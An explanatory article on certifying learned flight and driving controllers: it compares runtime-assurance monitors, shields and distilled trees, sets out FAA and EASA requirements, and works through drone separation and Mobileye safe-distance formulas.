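| Synthesis from a specification | The number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables | Caution against the worst case in the model, which can make a task impossible | Events outside the model and requirements nobody wrote down |
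| Certification by random testing | The number of simulations, especially for very low failure rates | Higher reward than ordinary training on one simulated robot, lower on another | The permitted failure rate and disturbances the simulator never generates |
| Verification of a trained network | The network's size and type, and the length of time a closed-loop proof must cover | None during operation, but retraining for a proof can make the network more cautious | The machine's motion, if the proof covers only the network's outputs |
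| Shield | The number of states in the safety model | Anything from a gain to complete failure at the task, depending on the model and risk limit | Hazards missing from the model and, usually, reaching the goal |
| Safety filter or backup controller | The region from which the backup can recover, and the computing time per decision | Little on simple tasks, but about half the reward or more on several simulated robots | Effects missing from the model, such as wind or a damaged motor |
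| Distilled tree or program | The number of state variables and how much a person can read | Almost none on simple control tasks, often substantial on robots and Atari games | Everything without a separate proof, and the original network if it stays in control |
| Human-written rules around a learned policy | The number of rules and the conflicts between them | Unnecessary stops and other excess caution | Situations no rule covers and how the learned part carries out a permitted action |

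## Certification and where each approach is in use

A learned controller that does well in tests still needs approval before it can fly passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants this approval in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants it in Europe. Both want evidence that the whole aircraft is safe with the controller on board.

### What a certifier asks for

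The amount of evidence needed for certification depends on how much harm a failure could do. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes five classes of failure, from no effect on safety to catastrophic. The class determines a *design assurance level*, which sets how rigorously the maker must develop and check each part.

Much of the work of certifying ordinary software is tracing requirements. If a maker certified the braking car like an aircraft, the requirement never to hit the obstacle would lead to a rule that the car must brake at a gap of 4 and speed 3, and then to a line of code. A reviewer could follow these links in both directions and question any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

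Training sets a neural network's parameters, which are the most detailed description of what it does, but nobody can trace an individual parameter to a requirement. Engineers also can't list in advance all the ways a network might misbehave, as they would for a pump. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning therefore warns that traditional design assurance isn't enough for such systems.

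Proofs can replace some of the missing traceability links. Network verification checks a network's output directly against a requirement. A shield or backup controller moves the requirement to a separate component that engineers can trace in the usual way. Replacing the network with a decision tree could also restore the links, since a reviewer can compare each branch with the requirements. The roadmap lists formal methods and runtime assurance as research topics, but it doesn't mention replacing networks with trees.

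The FAA distinguishes policies that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in flight. A maker can submit each new version of a fixed policy for approval, but nobody can approve every version of a policy that changes during a flight. In 2024 the agency thought regulators might agree on methods for the most critical fixed systems within three to five years. It gave continued learning a lower priority.

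In the meantime, the FAA works out criteria with each maker, starting with less critical functions. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes this as building from concrete examples instead of regulating every possibility in advance. Progress has been slow. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a 2026 report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned flight control and collision avoidance.

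### How much explanation regulators want

Conventional certification assumes that the designer can explain every aspect of a design. The FAA acknowledges that this assumption doesn't carry over easily to AI, but its roadmap lists explainability only as a subject for research and sets no standard for readability. The FAA does insist that pilots understand the modes and malfunctions of any automation they use. It also warns against calling AI a copilot, because that blurs the designer's responsibility for the system.

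In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for the information that users, organizations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It also asks that the level of explanation suit the situation.

Neither regulator asks for a policy that people can read in full. Suppose an opaque network advises a pilot to descend because another aircraft is approaching. A display showing that aircraft, the predicted closest approach and the conditions in which the network is unreliable might give the pilot all the explanation EASA wants. A decision tree with 1,800 tests would describe the policy completely, but a pilot could not use it in the cockpit.

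EASA also asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It sorts systems into levels:

- At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions.
- At Level 1, it assists a person who decides.
- At Level 2, it acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

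A learned policy that steers an aircraft would be at Level 2 or 3, where European guidance is newest. EASA had already used special conditions to apply its first two concept papers, on systems that support people, to certification projects. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that added Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

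### What runtime assurance has to show

Runtime assurance already has an industry standard, F3269. The standards organization ASTM International published it for drones in 2017 and released a broader second edition in 2021. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the draft of the second edition, which they helped write. The draft design surrounds an untrusted controller with a monitor, a switch and one or more backup controllers. An input manager checks data before these trusted parts use it. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) presents NASA's preliminary recommendations and compares them with the published standard.

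The monitor has to detect trouble in all foreseeable operating conditions, early enough for the backup to recover. Its maker must also show that whatever disables the learned controller won't disable the monitor. If both get the aircraft's position from the same satellite receiver, a bad signal could send the aircraft off course without the monitor detecting it. Brat and Pai want safety properties stated precisely, and in formal logic if possible. They accept that a monitor for a more dangerous function may raise more false alarms.

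The backup may perform worse than the learned controller, but it must keep the system safe starting from any state in which the monitor might switch to it. It must also be available immediately and work in every condition in which the learned controller operates.

The switch must connect exactly one controller to the machine at any time, and changing controllers must not cause dangerous jolts, delays or instability. When several monitors recommend different backups, a priority rule must determine which one takes over.

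In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the trusted parts (the monitor, switch and backup) need the same assurance level as the function they guard. For example, if a flight controller's failure could be catastrophic, all three need level A, the strictest.

The draft also allows the learned controller to operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If a delivery drone's network can fly in winds of up to 15 metres per second, but its backup can land safely only in winds of up to 10, the operator must keep the drone on the ground in winds above 10, or the designer must build a better backup.

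ASTM and NASA differ on whether the learned controller needs its own assurance. ASTM allows functions that haven't gone through traditional development assurance, although it warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design. Brat and Pai of NASA argue that the maker must still assure the learned part, because the system's parts could interact in dangerous ways that nobody foresaw.

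A calculation supports their caution. Suppose a network does something dangerous once in 100 flight hours and the monitor misses one such event in 10,000. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, there will be one unprotected failure per million hours. Regulators usually want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be about a thousand times rarer than that. Making the network a thousand times more reliable would close the gap without any change to the monitor, but nobody has settled how to show that a network is that reliable.

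ASTM's approach lets engineers improve the learned controller after certification with few changes to the approved parts. That would suit a network they retrain on the ground after each batch of flights. NASA's position would require more new evidence after each retraining.

The FAA's roadmap raises three questions about runtime assurance: whether the designers built the right model for judging the learned system, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why a backup guaranteed to be safe isn't always in control. The usual answer to the third is that the learned controller performs better. In the microgrid simulations, for example, the neural network settled the voltage faster than the backup. If the learned controller is only slightly better, the certifier can reasonably ask why the system includes it.

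### A machine-checked proof of the architecture

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to show that the monitor-and-backup design works without knowing what is inside the learned controller. They built on differential dynamic logic, which Prebet and colleagues used for their car. The proof applies to any system that meets three conditions:

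- The machine starts in a safe state that also satisfies either the monitor's condition or a handover condition.
- Between two checks, the learned controller can't make the machine unsafe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition holds.
- From any state that satisfies the handover condition, the backup keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

An engineer then has to prove these conditions for a particular machine, usually from limits on how fast it can move.

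One of their examples is a delivery drone that meets another drone head-on between tall buildings. If the other drone comes too close, the backup moves the first one sideways. Let $D$ be the required separation, $A$ the sideways acceleration, $V$ the top speed of each drone and $\tau$ the longest time between checks. Moving sideways by $D$ takes $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds, so the learned controller may stay in charge only while the distance ahead exceeds

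$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right)$$

With a required separation of 50 metres, an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a top speed of 20 metres per second, the sideways move takes 5 seconds. If the monitor checks once per second, the backup has to take over at 290 metres, and each extra second between checks would add 40 metres to that distance. The sensor designer can therefore use these figures from the proof as requirements.

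Another example shows that people still have to read the definitions in a machine-checked proof. One drone follows another and must brake before it gets too close. Suppose their speeds can differ by up to 10 metres per second and the follower slows down at 5 metres per second squared. With continuous checks, the formula in the paper correctly requires 10 metres beyond the minimum separation. With one second between checks, it requires only 7.5 metres, but the follower needs 20 because it could cover 10 metres before the next check and another 10 while braking. The mistake may be only in the printed formula and not in the version the theorem prover checked, but an assessor would have to find out.

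### Hazards outside the monitor's proof

Slagel and colleagues leave aside the many difficulties of installing runtime assurance in an industrial system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) looks for some of these difficulties in a planned flight test. A neural network would fly one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with another flown by a human pilot. A safety filter would make the smallest corrections needed to avoid a collision or a breach of a geofence. A separate monitor would hand control to a safety pilot aboard the wingman if it left a restricted flight envelope, and the safety pilot could also take over at any time.

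The researchers drew a diagram of every signal between the people, computers and aircraft. For each signal they asked what would happen if it was wrong, missing, early or late, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. They then wrote a requirement to deal with each dangerous case.

In many of these cases, a proof about the filter would still be valid but wouldn't cover the failure. If the lead aircraft reports the wrong position, the filter can keep the wingman a safe distance from that position but not from the aircraft itself. If an operator mistypes the geofence, the filter will enforce the wrong boundary. The researchers want both aircraft to check whether reported positions are plausible, and the operator's display to check the geofence.

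Mismatched units are another risk. If the filter correctly calculates a speed of 300 feet per second but the next component reads the number as knots, the aircraft will be commanded to fly at about 506 feet per second, which is 69% too fast. A correct command can also arrive too late because the computation took too long or two clocks drifted apart.

The filter also deliberately did not account for jet wash, the turbulent air behind another aircraft, which can make the wingman lose control. Hobbs and colleagues left this hazard to the safety pilot. That may work in a flight test, but an aircraft without a pilot would need another safeguard.

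The operator could also switch the filter off and then on again when the aircraft was already too close to the other one or outside the geofence. The safety proof assumes the aircraft starts in a safe state, so it wouldn't apply. The researchers' remedy is a warning before the operator turns the filter back on.

A more complete proof could cover some of these hazards, as Slagel and colleagues' proof does with delayed checks. But somebody has to think of a hazard before adding it to the model, and going through the signals one by one is a good way to find them. The analysis gives no probabilities, and the test was hypothetical, so it doesn't show which problems would be common in practice.

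### Where the methods are in use

The table includes systems that guard human pilots as well as learned controllers, because the same safeguards can serve both.

| System | Safeguard or readable part | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS on military aircraft | Automatic recovery from a dive toward the ground | In service |
| ACAS X collision avoidance | Advice computed from a model of risk | Aviation standard |
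| VENOM F-16s | Human pilot who can take over from the AI | Field-tested |
| Adaptive controller on an experimental aircraft | Human safety pilot | Field-tested |
| Automatic taxiing | Automatic stop for obstacles | Field-tested |
| Waymo's driverless cars | Separate check of learned plans | In service |
| Mobileye's driving systems | Explicit rules for safe distances | In service as driver assistance |
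| Powertrain control | Look-up table made from a decision tree | Simulated |
| Building climate control | Decision trees | Mostly simulated |

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the clearest success, and Brat and Pai describe it as runtime assurance in service on military aircraft. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, for instance after blacking out from high g-forces, the system flies the aircraft to safety and then returns control.

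Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. This is strong evidence that a monitor and backup can work in everyday flying, but weaker evidence that they can work with learned controllers. A neural network may make different mistakes from a pilot, and make them more often. It may also keep giving commands that bring the aircraft back to the edge of its safe set, which an unconscious pilot doesn't do.

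ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, warns pilots about other aircraft. The FAA says the ACAS X standards replaced hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The designers of ACAS X compute its advice from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, so the method is closer to synthesis than to training a neural network. The ACAS Xu neural networks were only a research prototype. The standards don't show how many aircraft carry ACAS X.

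Learned policies have flown real aircraft, but with people ready to take over. The US Air Force's VENOM programme is putting AI software in control of modified F-16s in 2026, after earlier work on the single X-62A VISTA. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a much older example, an experimental aircraft whose neural network learned in flight how the aircraft differed from the designers' model. Engineers had flown it with this kind of controller for two decades, with a human safety pilot as backup. These flights show that the software can fly, but they provide less evidence of how safe it would be without the pilot.

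Airbus has tested an airliner that taxied, took off and landed using cameras and image recognition. Autonomy Global quotes a speaker whose system stopped for an unexpected object on a taxiway without pilot input. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait, so it makes sense to gain experience with these systems during taxiing.

Driverless cars already carry passengers without anyone at the wheel. Waymo says that a separate layer of software in its cars checks the plans its learned models generate. Mobileye has published the rules it uses for this purpose, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car at speed $v$ behind another at speed $v_o$, the minimum distance is

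$$d = v\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_o^2}{2B}$$

or 0 if the result is negative. Here $\rho$ is the following car's response time, $a$ is the most it might accelerate during that time, $b$ is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and $B$ is the hardest braking expected from the car ahead. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for $a$, $b$ and $B$, the minimum distance is 56.5 metres.

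The formula is short enough for a regulator to read, but the values used in it matter as much as its structure. If the following car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the minimum distance falls to about 26 metres. Someone has to decide which figure is reasonable on a wet road with worn tyres. The companies' descriptions don't show how often a check rejects a learned plan, or what the car does when that happens.

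In powertrain control, which manages a car's engine and transmission, researchers have trained a neural network, copied it into a decision tree of limited depth and turned the tree into a look-up table. Control engineers already know how to inspect and adjust such tables. A table with two inputs, each divided into 20 ranges, would have 400 entries, and an engineer could test every one. Each further input divided the same way would multiply the number of entries by 20, as it would in a grid of states.

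Researchers have also distilled building climate controllers into decision trees. A tree might lower the heating when a room is empty and the outdoor temperature is above some threshold. A building manager can understand that rule and may see when it is wrong, for example because the room will fill up in ten minutes. But most of the evidence comes from simulated buildings, and few simulations include occupant behavior such as leaving a window open all winter.

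### Why the fields differ

A safety proof is much more useful when the model behind it is accurate. Auto GCAS mainly needs a map of the terrain, which is fixed, and a model of how its own aircraft can manoeuvre. A car has to share the road with pedestrians and other drivers, whose behaviour nobody can model as accurately. Mobileye's formula assumes limits on how other drivers behave, so its guarantee fails when someone exceeds them.

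The fallback matters just as much. A jet heading for the ground can usually pull up. A car can stop, but stopping in a motorway lane may cause a crash. If a learned heating controller fails, an ordinary thermostat can take over, and the likely result is a few hours of discomfort.

Applications also differ in how much time people have to read a controller's rules while it is running. Nobody can consult a decision tree in the last seconds before an F-16 hits the ground, but a building usually warms up slowly enough for its manager to read the rule, disagree with it and change the setting. Engineers can read any controller before they install it, but then they have to anticipate the situations in which it will fail.

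Regulation also affects the choice. Aviation authorities approve a design before it enters service and expect the maker to trace safety requirements through it. A separate monitor suits this process because engineers can develop it like conventional software. In the United States, car makers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software in advance the way the FAA approves aircraft. Waymo and Mobileye have therefore had more freedom to decide what their checks should prove.
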